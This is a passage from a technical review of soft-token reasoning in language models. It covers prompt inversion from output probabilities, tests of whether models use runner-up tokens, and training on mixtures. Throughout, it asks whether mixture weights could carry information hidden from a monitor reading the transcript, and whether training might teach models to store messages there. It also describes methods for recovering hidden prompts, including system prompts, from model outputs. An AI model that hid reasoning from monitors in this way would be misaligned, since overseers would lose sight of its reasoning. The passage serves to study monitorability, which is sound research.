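Morris and colleagues also trained small inverters on shortened lists of probabilities from GPT-2. They scored the reconstructed prompts with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. The score was 38.5 with the full vocabulary and 21.4 with the 1,000 most likely tokens, which held 98 per cent of the probability on average. It fell to 4.6 with the ten most likely tokens, no better than with the single most likely one. On this evidence, a Soft Thinking mixture of ten or fifteen tokens would reveal almost nothing about the prompt beyond what its top token reveals.

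However, a reconstruction may fail because the inverter is too weak. In the same series of experiments, a larger inverter raised the score on full lists from 38.5 to 47.8, although the probabilities contained no more information than before. Inverter results therefore give a lower bound on the information in the probabilities.

Searching for the input directly, without a trained inverter, gives a much higher bound for short lists. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) do this in *GPT, But Backwards* with a program called SODA, which uses the target model's own parameters. SODA proposes an input, compares the resulting probabilities with the observed ones, and adjusts the input to reduce the difference. They tested it mainly on random strings of tokens, where knowing English doesn't help guess the missing parts.

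The table shows how often SODA exactly recovered random inputs of one to three tokens. The target was TinyStories-33M, a very small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Information available at each output step | One output step | Ten output steps |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Text and top token's value | 1.6% | 26.1% |
| Top 5 values | 19.5% | 66.7% |
| Top 10 values | 34.7% | 86.2% |
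| Top 25 values | 54.7% | 94.9% |
| Top 100 values | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| All values | 99.9% | 98.0% |

A random three-token input holds about 47 bits, three times as much as one printed token can carry, so text from a single step is bound to give a poor result. The row for ten values is the most relevant to soft tokens because ten worked best for the DeepSeek models in Soft Thinking. With ten values from each of ten steps, SODA recovered 86.2 per cent of the inputs, compared with 9.1 per cent from the text of the same ten steps. Both results used the same search method and model, so this is the cleanest evidence that even a short list of probabilities holds far more information than its top token. The setup differs slightly from Soft Thinking, which rescales the surviving weights to sum to one and so removes a number that SODA had, the total probability of the listed tokens.

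The inputs were also very short, and recovery becomes much harder as they grow. On random inputs of up to ten tokens, Skapars and colleagues recovered 79.5 per cent from the full list of values at one step, compared with 3.6 per cent from 25 tokens of output text. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model, recovery from the full list fell from 99.6 per cent at two tokens to 42.4 per cent at five and zero at ten. Some of this decline must come from the difficulty of finding one string among an enormous number. Whenever SODA found an input that reproduced the full list of values, it was the original one.

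This agrees with the proof that different texts almost always lead to different hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* also reports billions of comparisons on six models without a collision. Its exact recovery algorithm works through the prompt one position at a time, trying tokens until one gives the observed hidden state. However, the algorithm needs the hidden state at every position. The paper leaves recovery from the last state alone, which determines the next-token probabilities, to future work.

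### Combining several steps

A full list of probabilities is so large that earlier inverters were limited to one step. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) found a way to shorten the list without losing information.

As before, h is the last hidden state, a vector of d numbers, and wₖ is token k's row of the output matrix. The softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total, so that total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

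log pₖ − log pᵣ = (wₖ − wᵣ) · h.

Here r is any fixed reference token. Each difference is a linear function of h, so anyone who knows the matrix can solve for h from d linearly independent differences and then calculate all the other probabilities. The full list therefore has only d degrees of freedom, however large the vocabulary. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 log-probabilities would be enough to determine all 100,277, based on an outside estimate of the model's dimension. This is the same dependence on h as in the rank argument for soft tokens, but before any averaging of embeddings.

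Nazir and colleagues kept the log-probabilities of d + 100 randomly chosen tokens and trained the inverter on the differences, rather than solving for h. With one step of output, it did about as well as an inverter given the full list. The compact form made it practical to train on 16 or 32 steps and test on up to 64. For Llama 2 Chat, exact recovery of instructions similar to the training data rose from 24.3 per cent with one step to 51.1 per cent with 64.

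The largest reported improvement, from 17 to 60 per cent, was on programming requests to the same model:

| Input to the inverter | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Probabilities from one step, compact form | 3.2% |
| Probabilities from one step, tuned version of the 2023 method | 8.2% |
| Output text only | 16.9% |
| Probabilities from 16 steps | 23.4% |
| Probabilities from 64 steps | 60.5% |

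The 17 per cent comes from Output2prompt, a text-only method, so the comparison changes both the inverter and the kind of input. Text also did better here than the probabilities from any single step. A long answer gives an inverter many clues, and a chat model often paraphrases the request before answering.

Some of the 60 per cent must come from the same clues, because Nazir and colleagues had the target model choose its most likely token at each step, so the probabilities also determine the text. When they followed the inverter's guesses step by step, it could recover the prompt word "afraid" once the model wrote "fear". It recovered other words without such an obvious cue, such as "felt" when the model wrote "have".

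The inverter was much less successful on some other targets. For Llama 3 Instruct, a later model, it recovered 21.6 per cent of the programming requests with 32 steps. It did worse still on system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a chatbot. Its reconstructions of system prompts for Llama 2 Chat scored only 8 to 11 on BLEU before further training.

### Recovery from text alone

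Ordinary output reveals more about the prompt than the failure of the first text-based inverter suggested. In Nazir and colleagues' comparison, Output2prompt recovered 21.1 per cent of instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly, close to the 2023 result from one step's probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improved on Output2prompt by using the target model as part of the inverter. A trained encoder converts the output text into vectors, and the unchanged target model guesses the prompt from them. Across eight collections of prompts, this method recovered an average of 10.4 per cent of prompts exactly from the response text, compared with 4.0 per cent for Output2prompt.

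The 2023 method, which has access to probabilities, had a recovery rate of only 0.05 per cent in the same tests. Ye and colleagues used just 15,000 training prompts from each collection, and an inverter not already trained on probability lists probably needs far more. Recovery rates from different experiments are therefore a poor way to compare how much information text and probabilities hold.

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct a prompt from a single response, without access to the target model's parameters or probabilities. It uses text generated by the target to train a second model to predict text backwards, then runs that model from the end of the response back into the missing prompt. The paper reports an "exact" score of 64.8 on a small Qwen chat model, but this cannot be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. A perfectly recovered prompt scores 100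 on token F1, a measure of shared tokens, so the average F1 must be at least as high as the percentage of perfect recoveries, and the reported average is 63.6.

No inverter can always recover a prompt from the response text alone, because different prompts can produce the same response. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to "2". The model's probabilities would still differ slightly between the two prompts.

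Repeated sampling can expose such differences in text too. In one experiment from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a model received a system prompt to love a particular animal and wrote 10,000 responses consisting of number sequences. A search for the prompt that best predicted those numbers identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. No single sequence mentioned an animal, but together the samples revealed small shifts in the probabilities. Hard tokens therefore also carry information that readers do not notice, but extracting it here took thousands of samples, whereas a soft token passes on the values of the surviving probabilities in a single step.

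### Information that can be extracted and information the model uses

These experiments show that an ordinary model's probabilities contain detailed information about the text it has read. The model isn't trained to include this information, which is a by-product of computing the next token from everything before it. Morris and colleagues found four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, about equally easy to invert.

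But the recovered text was the prompt, which the model can already access through attention. Feeding the probabilities back as a soft token would give it a second, less complete copy, which would add no information for a monitor that has the prompt. Prompt recovery does not test the important question for leakage, which is whether the weights also carry something that appears in neither the prompt nor the transcript, such as an intermediate result or a rejected answer.

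The decoder may also supply knowledge of its own. One prompt in Morris and colleagues' tests asked about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and its publication in 1937. The inverter produced a similar question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, with the correct date of 1951. The probabilities did not favour either title, and the date must have come from what T5 had learned about books. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the same problem for tools that describe a model's hidden states in words. Such a tool may reconstruct the input text and then answer from its own knowledge, which reveals little about how the target model processed the input. SODA's success on random strings rules out this explanation for its results, but SODA is also an outside program that can run the target model thousands of times to recover one input.

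A model reasoning in soft tokens has no such help and has to interpret an unfamiliar average of embeddings in a single pass.

The number-sequence experiments show that information can be present without having any effect. Training a second copy of a model on such sequences sometimes gives it the first copy's favourite animal, an effect called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports cases where the search identified the animal but the trained copy showed no sign of the preference. The preference could appear when the researchers changed the training method, for instance by adjusting only the copy's embeddings, so whether the information affected behaviour depended on how they trained the copy. The corresponding test for soft tokens is to change the weights while keeping the same top token, and measure whether the model's later steps change.

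## Do models trained on ordinary text use more than the top token?

The most direct way to test whether a model uses its runner-up tokens is to replace a soft token with the embedding of its top token and measure how much the model's later behaviour changes. Greedy decoding, which always feeds back the single most likely token, in effect makes this replacement at every step. Comparing Soft Thinking with greedy decoding therefore shows what the rest of the mixture adds across a whole solution.

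### Accuracy with and without the mixture

Wu and colleagues ran three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters on eight benchmarks (four in mathematics, one in science and three in programming). They used Zhang and colleagues' code with its usual temperature and initial limit of 30 tokens. On the three smallest test sets, they averaged the results of 32 attempts at each problem. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Sampled text" means hard tokens drawn at random at the same temperature.

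| Model | Greedy text | Sampled text | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 71.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 |

An earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues listed the DeepSeek model's average score under Soft Thinking as 72.13, but the eight scores in that row average 71.50, the figure in the published version.

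Soft Thinking did worse than sampled text on all three models. Wu and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as greedy decoding. The two scored within a tenth of a point of each other on the DeepSeek model, but Soft Thinking was 2.6 points below greedy decoding on QwQ-32B and 2.4 points above it on Skywork, so the runner-up tokens brought no consistent gain. Some of the larger differences also rest on very few problems. For example, Soft Thinking's eight-point lead over greedy decoding on AMC 2023 with Skywork amounts to about three of the set's 40 competition problems.

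*The Illusion of Superposition?* reports a separate run of QwQ-32B. On AIME 2024, the model scored 77.29 per cent with hard tokens and 75.83 or 76.25 per cent with Soft Thinking, depending on the early-stopping setting, so the run did not reproduce the 83.33 per cent that Zhang and colleagues reported. Soft Thinking's solutions were 7 to 12 per cent shorter. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, mixtures of ten tokens shortened solutions by 2.4 per cent without the stopping rule and by 6.2 per cent with it, so much of the shortening came from the rule.

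### The prediction after a single soft token

Accuracy could stay the same even if the hidden weights were steering the reasoning, so Wu and colleagues also looked at individual steps. They had QwQ-32B work through the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 and collected its predictions at nearly a million reasoning steps. To compare inputs, they ran the model three times from the same point: with the whole soft token, with the top token alone, and with the runner-up token alone. They measured how far apart the resulting next-token probabilities were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is zero for identical predictions and reaches its maximum, 0.69 nats, when the two predictions have no token in common. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

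The prediction from the soft token was usually almost identical to the prediction from the top token, with divergences clustered around zero. The divergence between the soft token's prediction and the runner-up's was often close to the maximum.

This contrast looks decisive, but a model that gave every token its exact due would often produce it too. Suppose that two tokens lead to entirely different continuations, and that the model's prediction after a mixture is the weighted average of its predictions after each token alone. The divergences, in nats, would then be:

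| Weight of the top token | Divergence from the top token's prediction | Divergence from the runner-up's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

When the top token has a weight of 0.99, a model that averages the tokens perfectly is nearly impossible to distinguish from one that ignores the second token completely. Telling them apart requires steps where more than one token has substantial weight.

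Wu and colleagues report one such step. After "Okay" and a comma, the model's mixture was 0.56 "so" and 0.44 "let". At the next step, "I" had a probability of 0.901 and "there" 0.058, both natural after "so". The obvious continuations of "let", "me" and "'s", each had a probability below one in a million. A weighted average of the predictions after "so" and "let" would have given them a large share of the 0.44 weight on "let".

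Even this doesn't show that the model's layers discarded "let". Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, points out that the softmax would distort the result even if every layer preserved the mixture perfectly. If the final scores are the weighted average of the scores for tokens A and B alone, the probability of a next token y becomes

q(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w × q_B(y)^(1−w),

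where w is the weight on A. This is a geometric average, in which a word needs some support from both tokens. Suppose that "me" has a probability of 0.9 after "let" but one in a billion after "so". With the weights above, the formula gives it about one in 100,000 before rescaling. The layers could have kept both words in view while the output showed only one.

### Reading an intermediate layer through the vocabulary

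The logit lens is a technique for looking inside the layers. It applies the output matrix W and the softmax, which normally act only on the last layer's hidden state, to the hidden state at an earlier layer ℓ:

p^(ℓ) = softmax(W h^(ℓ)).

The result is a list of the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Wu and colleagues first normalise the state, as the model does before its real output. The lens works best in the upper layers. Lower layers can hold information in directions that W does not turn into recognisable words, particularly in models that keep W separate from the embeddings.

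Wu and colleagues chose steps where the two leading tokens led to clearly different predictions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They then ran the same three passes and, at each layer, compared the ten leading words for the mixture with the five leading words for each token alone. Over the first two or three layers, the overlap rose for both tokens. After that, the mixture's list gradually came to include all of the top token's words, while its overlap with the runner-up's list fell, though not to zero, because the two single-token lists shared some words.

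This is better evidence than the million-step comparison because the runner-up had substantial weight. It suggests the network starts with both tokens and then favours one. But the method records only which words are on a list, so it would miss a runner-up that slightly changed the probabilities of the top token's words.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* uses the same lens to compare the entropy of predictions at five layers of QwQ-32B. The researchers ran each problem once with soft tokens and once with greedy hard tokens, measuring entropy every 50 steps. They reasoned that if the model kept several possibilities open, its intermediate predictions should be more spread out with soft tokens. The two entropy profiles were nearly identical, high in the early and middle layers and almost zero at the last. But the runs could diverge into different text, and most mixtures were close to a single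 token anyway, so we would expect the averages to match whether or not the model can read a mixture.

### Replacing one token at a time

A second experiment in the same paper avoids the first of these problems. At every fiftieth step of a Soft Thinking run, the researchers compared two passes over the whole sequence, one with the current soft token and one with its top token's embedding in its place. Both passes kept all the earlier soft tokens.

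The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two passes' predictions reached at most about 0.1 nats, roughly the difference between a 50/50 choice and a 71/29 one. In the middle layers it was around 0.0001. The hidden states also pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for Qwen2-1.5B, a much smaller model without reasoning training. The main charts are captioned as covering 500 problems, but according to the appendix they use only five selected ones. Further charts cover the full test sets and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the divergence stays near zero beyond the first quarter of the layers.

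The researchers' own results count against their conclusion that a soft token becomes functionally identical to a hard one within the first few layers. The soft-token and hard-token passes differ only in the current token, and their divergence is largest at the first and last layers. Any difference at the last layer must therefore have come through the hidden states of the middle layers, where the lens shows almost no difference. Those layers must have carried some information about the mixture in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

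### How mixed the mixtures were

The mixing entropy of the soft tokens in these runs averaged 0.18 nats (0.26 bits) for QwQ-32B and 0.10 nats (0.14 bits) for Qwen2-1.5B. A mixture of two tokens with weights of 0.956 and 0.044 has an entropy of 0.18 nats. Replacing such a mixture with its top token barely changes the input, so a small effect is unsurprising.

These averages could hide a minority of steps that matter. Their standard deviations, 0.34 and 0.26 nats, are larger than the means. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If no step exceeded that, QwQ-32B's mean of 0.18 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.30. Its standard deviation was 0.34, so some of its mixtures must have been more spread out than an even split between two tokens.

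The cosine similarities have a similar pattern. QwQ-32B's average is 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.025, six times the gap between the average and 1. The same figures would result if 97.5 per cent of the measurements were exactly 1 and the rest were 0.84. Even a similarity of 0.996 leaves a perpendicular component about 9 per cent as long as the hidden state. Measures of direction cannot show whether later layers use that component.

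The runs also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which gives about 40 test points per problem. QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME problems often exceed 10,000 tokens, so most of a long solution went untested.

However, they also found that when the model was unsure, the competing tokens were mostly punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", or prepositions, and seldom represented different ideas that mattered to the problem. If that is typical, even a model that used its mixtures well would get little information from them about alternative lines of reasoning.

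### Mixtures with real competition

*The Illusion of Superposition?* repeats its layer readings with the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens weighted equally, which removes the objection that the mixtures were too lopsided to test anything. The middle layers still look almost the same as with the top token alone. But with three equally weighted tokens, QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 93.97 per cent, compared with about 96.8 per cent for normal mixtures under the same stopping rule, and its solutions were about a third longer. The other tokens therefore had a harmful effect that the layer readings did not show.

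Backour tested balanced mixtures more systematically on models from 2026. Each of 1,000 test questions has a slot for a blend of two words, as in "[lava/fridge] is hot or cold?" For a blend with weight w on the first word, he recorded the hidden state h(w) and calculated how far it lies along the line between the states for the two pure words:

α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖².

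His score is 1 if the weights are perfectly preserved, meaning α(w) equals w, and 0 if the state jumps from one word to the other when w passes one half. At 0, the only information left about the weights along this line is which word had more, and a top-token transcript already shows that. For comparison, he ran untrained copies of each model, with the same architecture but random parameters.

| Model | Score at the last layer | Score of untrained copies |
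|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Within each family, larger models preserved less of the mixture. In a three-word version, one word had half the weight and the other two had a quarter each, but the model gave 99.5 per cent of the probability to the heaviest word's colour. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary models reduce a mixture to its top token, because it doesn't depend on lopsided mixtures.

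The formula measures position only along the line between the two pure states, so it cannot detect any trace of the mixture in other directions. The average score also does not show where each pair of words switches. If one pair switched at 0.4, a word with 0.45 of the weight could decide the answer while the transcript printed the other word.

Earlier experiments found smoother behaviour. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. The answer shifted gradually from yes to no as the weight moved towards "bananas". Asked for the most common colour, the model answered "green" for intermediate blends, though it gave that answer for neither word alone. Several other models did the same. The second-ranked token led to an answer that the top token alone would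 not have given, which is a small example of leakage.

Marro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models represent a fruit between apples and bananas. Backour's formula allows a simpler explanation. Suppose that after "apples" the probabilities of red, green and yellow are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.01, and after "bananas" they are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.80. An even geometric average makes green the most likely of the three, at 51 per cent, because it is the only colour with a probability of at least 0.10 after both words. The model can therefore favour green without any concept of an intermediate fruit, though its output must depend on both words. Marro and colleagues used older models and closely related words, whereas many of Backour's pairs are opposites. Either difference could explain why his models switched so abruptly.

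*Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) writes three short drafts of a text at once by feeding Llama 2 7B a weighted average of the embeddings of the drafts' latest tokens. Over the first ten steps, the model's response to the average had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the weighted sum of its responses to the separate tokens. This is a loose match, with an angle of up to 53 degrees, and it worsened over longer stretches. The drafts were readable, but the program used tables of common word sequences to work out which continuation fitted which draft. The drafts also often differed by a single word, such as "struck" or "hit" an iceberg, so one continuation suited them all and the model could extend them without keeping track of three separate texts.

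### Effects that appear later

Most of these tests examine the prediction made directly after the soft token, but leakage also includes effects on later steps. In Wu and colleagues' layer readings, both tokens were present in the first two or three layers. The model could in principle use attention to retrieve the runner-up from those layers many steps later, even if it had no effect on the immediate prediction.

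Small effects can also add up. Wu and colleagues joined the top tokens from each Soft Thinking run into a text and compared it with greedy text using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The Soft Thinking text was much closer to greedy text than sampled text was, which supports their view that the model mostly follows its top token. But the similarity declined as they extended the comparison from 32 tokens to 1,024. They attribute the decline to the additional information in the soft tokens, which sometimes leads the model to a different continuation. If a mixture had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the next top token at each step, the chance of at least one change would be 63 per cent after 1,000 steps and nearly 100 per cent after 10,000.

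The drift shows that the runner-up tokens affect the reasoning, but not that the model uses the information they carry. Even a small, meaningless disturbance to the input could eventually change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. A useful control would add random noise of the same size to the top token's embedding and check whether the text drifts as fast.

Backour's analysis of the feedback loop suggests that a particular set of weights does not last long when the model keeps turning it into new weights. He tracks the balance between two tokens with u = 2w − 1, which is 0 for an even mixture and ±1 when one token has all the weight. If the layers preserve mixtures perfectly, the balance at the next step is

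u′ = tanh((b + Lu)/2).

Here L measures how differently the two tokens rank the next pair of candidates, and b is a preference they share. When b is zero, the outcome depends on whether L exceeds 2. At L = 4, a mixture of 51 to 49 becomes 90 to 10 after six steps and settles at about 98 to 2. Below 2, mixtures of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70 both drift to an even split and become indistinguishable. In both cases the exact proportions fade, leaving at most the identity of the leading token. Measured values of L in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B were mostly above 2. Backour ran the two tokens as separate texts and mixed only their output scores, so his figures describe the feedback loop without the route through attention.

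### Why ordinary training favours the top token

Ordinary text contains no mixtures, so training on it doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a weight of 0.6 from 0.7. Correct prediction also depends on telling similar tokens apart, so the model might well learn to pull a mixture towards the nearest familiar token.

Two comparisons support this explanation. *The Illusion of Superposition?* tests Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training, on equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. Early copies produced widely spread predictions. As training went on, the predictions at the last layer became steadily more concentrated, while a version with random parameters showed no such change. Concentrated predictions don't prove that the model has settled on one of the mixed tokens. Backour's scores measure that more directly, and they also show that the trained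 models were less faithful than the untrained ones. The untrained models still scored well below 1, which supports Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the architecture also contributes.

A model that was never trained on mixtures has had no opportunity to learn to store messages in the mixture weights. When the weights do influence its output, as in the drift away from greedy text, the influence is more likely to be a side effect than hidden reasoning. This no longer holds once developers train a model on its own soft tokens, because training can then reward any use of the weights that improves the answers.

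## Does training teach models to use the weights?

In theory, training a model on its own soft tokens could teach it to read mixtures accurately, which would let it follow several branches of a search at once. Very small models trained to do this seem to succeed. The evidence is weaker for language models with a billion or more parameters. In the most direct test so far, models trained on soft tokens did slightly better when run without them.

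### How one soft token can hold several branches of a search

ProsQA is an artificial logic test from the Coconut paper. In a typical question, every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax. The model has to answer whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The statements form a graph, with an arrow from each word to the words that follow from it. After reaching "dax", a model that reasons in hard tokens has to write either "wug" or "zug" next. Only "wug" leads to the answer, and a model that picks "zug" reaches a dead end and has to go back. A soft token can put half its weight on each word. If the next step follows the arrows from both, the branch through "zug" ends and the branch through "wug" reaches "blicket".

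*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that quantifies this advantage. In a graph with n points, a two-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) can decide whether one point is reachable from another in a number of continuous steps proportional to n, compared with n² steps using hard tokens. For 1,000 points, that is roughly a thousand steps instead of a million. The hard-token figure is an upper bound, so a faster hard-token method may exist.

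Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, give a construction that uses averages of embeddings, and so stays inside the embedding hull. Their main task is the sign problem from the MUX experiments: choosing plus or minus for each number to get the smallest non-negative total. Each possible partial sum has its own token. For the numbers 2, 1 and 4, the ideal soft tokens are:

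| Numbers used so far | Reachable sums | Mixture weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, −2 | one half each |
| 2, 1 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | one quarter each |
| 2, 1, 4 | 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5, −7 | all on 1, the answer |

The correct hard-token chain is −2, −3, 1, and it has to choose the first two signs correctly before it reaches the 4. The soft chain delays the choice until the end. At the second step, a top-token transcript would show only whichever of the four sums had slightly more weight, perhaps 3, which does not lead to the correct answer. The weights also reflect how many sign choices produce each sum. After the numbers 1 and 1, two of the four sign choices give 0, so 0 has a weight of one half, while 2 and −2 have a quarter each.

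Gozeten and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the problem in this way by storing a sine and a cosine for every partial sum in separate coordinates. The coordinate count doubles with each added number. Four numbers need 32 coordinates, plus six to mark positions, and twenty would need more than two million. The parallel search saves steps but requires much wider vectors. Under a more general bound in the same paper, the number of dimensions needed to reliably recover which B of v possible states are in a mixture is at least proportional to B log(v/B).

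Their comparison with ordinary sampling makes the strong assumption that the model's prediction after a mixture equals the weighted average of its predictions after each token alone. If so, a single soft run gives exactly the average over all possible hard chains, each weighted by its probability. Zhang and colleagues needed the same linearity to justify Soft Thinking. Experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Backour show that models trained on ordinary text are far from linear in this way, so training on soft tokens would have to create the linearity.

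### Small models trained to search

Gozeten and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, giving them the ideal mixture as the target at every step. On sign problems with four numbers, a two-layer model scored 98.94 per cent, while the same design trained on the correct chain of hard tokens scored 84.92 and Coconut scored 92.58. On ProsQA, a four-layer model scored 93.37 per cent with soft tokens and 68.50 with hard tokens.

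They also varied how many of the sixteen possible routes the target mixtures included. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the sign problem.

| Routes in the mixture | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard tokens) | 55.48 | 70.43 | 84.92 |
| 4 | 64.20 | 88.31 | 99.04 |
| 8 | 67.42 | 95.81 | 99.08 |
| 16 | 55.27 | 96.56 | 98.94 |

A mixture of all the routes was no better than a single route with 16 dimensions, but larger mixtures helped a great deal with 24 or more, as expected from the bound on B. However, training specified exactly which weights these models should produce, and the task gives each partial sum its own token.

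Rewarding only correct answers does not by itself teach a model to spread its weight across tokens. Gozeten and colleagues took a hard-token model with 24 dimensions and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. Each reasoning step used the average of a few sampled tokens. In the best run, accuracy rose from 39.76 to 52.60 per cent, and the entropy of the first prediction fell from 0.37 to 0.06. They interpret the fall in entropy as the model learning to commit to fewer tokens.

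*The Illusion of Superposition?* tests how much trained Coconut models depend on their reasoning steps by removing the steps. Comparing two separately trained models doesn't show this. Coconut's steps can lie outside the embedding hull, so the results concern continuous reasoning in general and are not direct evidence about mixture weights. The researchers first trained a GPT-2 model, pretrained on ordinary text, to answer ProsQA questions with six continuous steps. It scored 99.0 per cent with the steps and 96.6 per cent with only the question. Written reasoning scored 85.3 per cent.

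Reading the hidden states through the output layer suggested why. In the written chain, the next word on the path ranked first at the early steps, and the final answer ranked first only at the end. In the Coconut model, the final answer ranked first from the start. The model had apparently learned a shortcut, computing the answer in a single pass over the question and then carrying it through the six steps, even though the task was designed to require a search.

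Models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task gave very different results:

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with continuous steps | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy without them | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The two-layer model's intermediate states also gave most weight to the correct next word while leaving a substantial share on its neighbours, as a parallel search would. The fall to 13.8 per cent probably overstates how much content the steps held. ProsQA questions offer two candidate answers, so a guess between them would be right about half the time, and a model scoring 13.8 per cent must often have named neither. This could happen because the model was trained to name the first word on the path after one continuous step, the second after two, and so on. Removing the steps therefore also removed its only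 indication of which word to name. Keeping the number of steps and scrambling their content would be a fairer test.

The researchers conclude that models with too much capacity tend to learn shortcuts. The fine-tuned GPT-2 is good evidence for this, but the 12-layer model is poor evidence because neither of its scores is far above guessing. The same results suggest that difficulty matters as much as size. A two-layer network cannot solve a four-step problem in one pass, so it has to use its intermediate steps. A large model might also have to use them if the problem is hard enough.

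### Reinforcement learning on noisy soft tokens

Butt and colleagues trained ordinary language models on soft tokens at a more practical scale, with chains of up to 512 tokens, whereas Coconut's training method had limited it to about six continuous steps. They used two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion. They needed only problems with known answers, not the written solutions that Coconut needs to train on.

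Their starting point was that plain Soft Thinking always produces the same chain for a given prompt, so reinforcement learning has no alternatives to compare. They therefore added random noise to every soft token:

s̃ = s + σε

Here s is the usual weighted average over the whole vocabulary, ε is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers, and σ is about a third of the typical size of an embedding. The log-probability of a noisy vector s̃ is −‖s̃ − s‖²/2σ², up to a constant, so vectors closer to the average the model computed are more probable. For each problem, the model produced 32 noisy chains and answers. Training then made chains that scored above the average of the other attempts more likely and the rest less likely. This moves the model's averages towards the noisy vectors that preceded correct answers.

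A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the right format earned 10, and anything else earned nothing. Since each soft token's probability depends on the soft tokens before it, training could in principle teach the model both to write useful information into the mixture weights and to read it back.

Butt and colleagues compared this with the same procedure on hard tokens and with a variant they call fuzzy tokens, in which they lowered the temperature to 0.0001 before adding the noise. At that temperature, a token that scores 0.001 higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight, so the mixture is practically a single token with noise added.

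The three kinds of training gave broadly similar accuracy when each model made one attempt, always choosing the most likely hard token. Soft training did better on pass@32, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 32 random attempts. On MATH-500, the smaller Llama model's pass@32 was 82.0 per cent before training, 82.2 after soft training on the MATH problem set and 78.7 after hard training on the same set. Hard training had made the model's attempts less varied, and soft training mostly avoided this. The difference was small on Qwen, and hard training did better on one set of olympiad problems.

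Results with fuzzy tokens show that mixing was not the main cause. In the same example, pass@32 was 81.5 per cent after fuzzy training, again close to the untrained model's score, and fuzzy training did about as well as soft training across the other Llama models. Both methods add noise, but a fuzzy token contains almost none of the runner-up token.

### Running soft-trained models on hard tokens

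Butt and colleagues tested every trained model with both soft and hard tokens. For a model trained on soft tokens, choosing the most likely hard token at each step removes the runner-up tokens and the weights, which makes it a substitution test of the whole chain. If the model had learned to keep intermediate results in the weights and needed them to answer, its accuracy should fall.

It did not. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, for one attempt and with no noise at test time.

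| Model and training problems | Trained on hard tokens, tested on hard | Trained on soft tokens, tested on hard | Trained on soft tokens, tested on soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 34.6 | 43.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 49.1 | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 49.6 | 44.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 20.2 | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 59.0 | 54.7 | 54.7 |

Across this and two other test sets, there are fifteen such comparisons for soft-trained models. Hard tokens did better in twelve, soft tokens did better in one, and two were ties. Hard tokens scored 1.1 points higher on average. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that removing the weights did not hurt performance.

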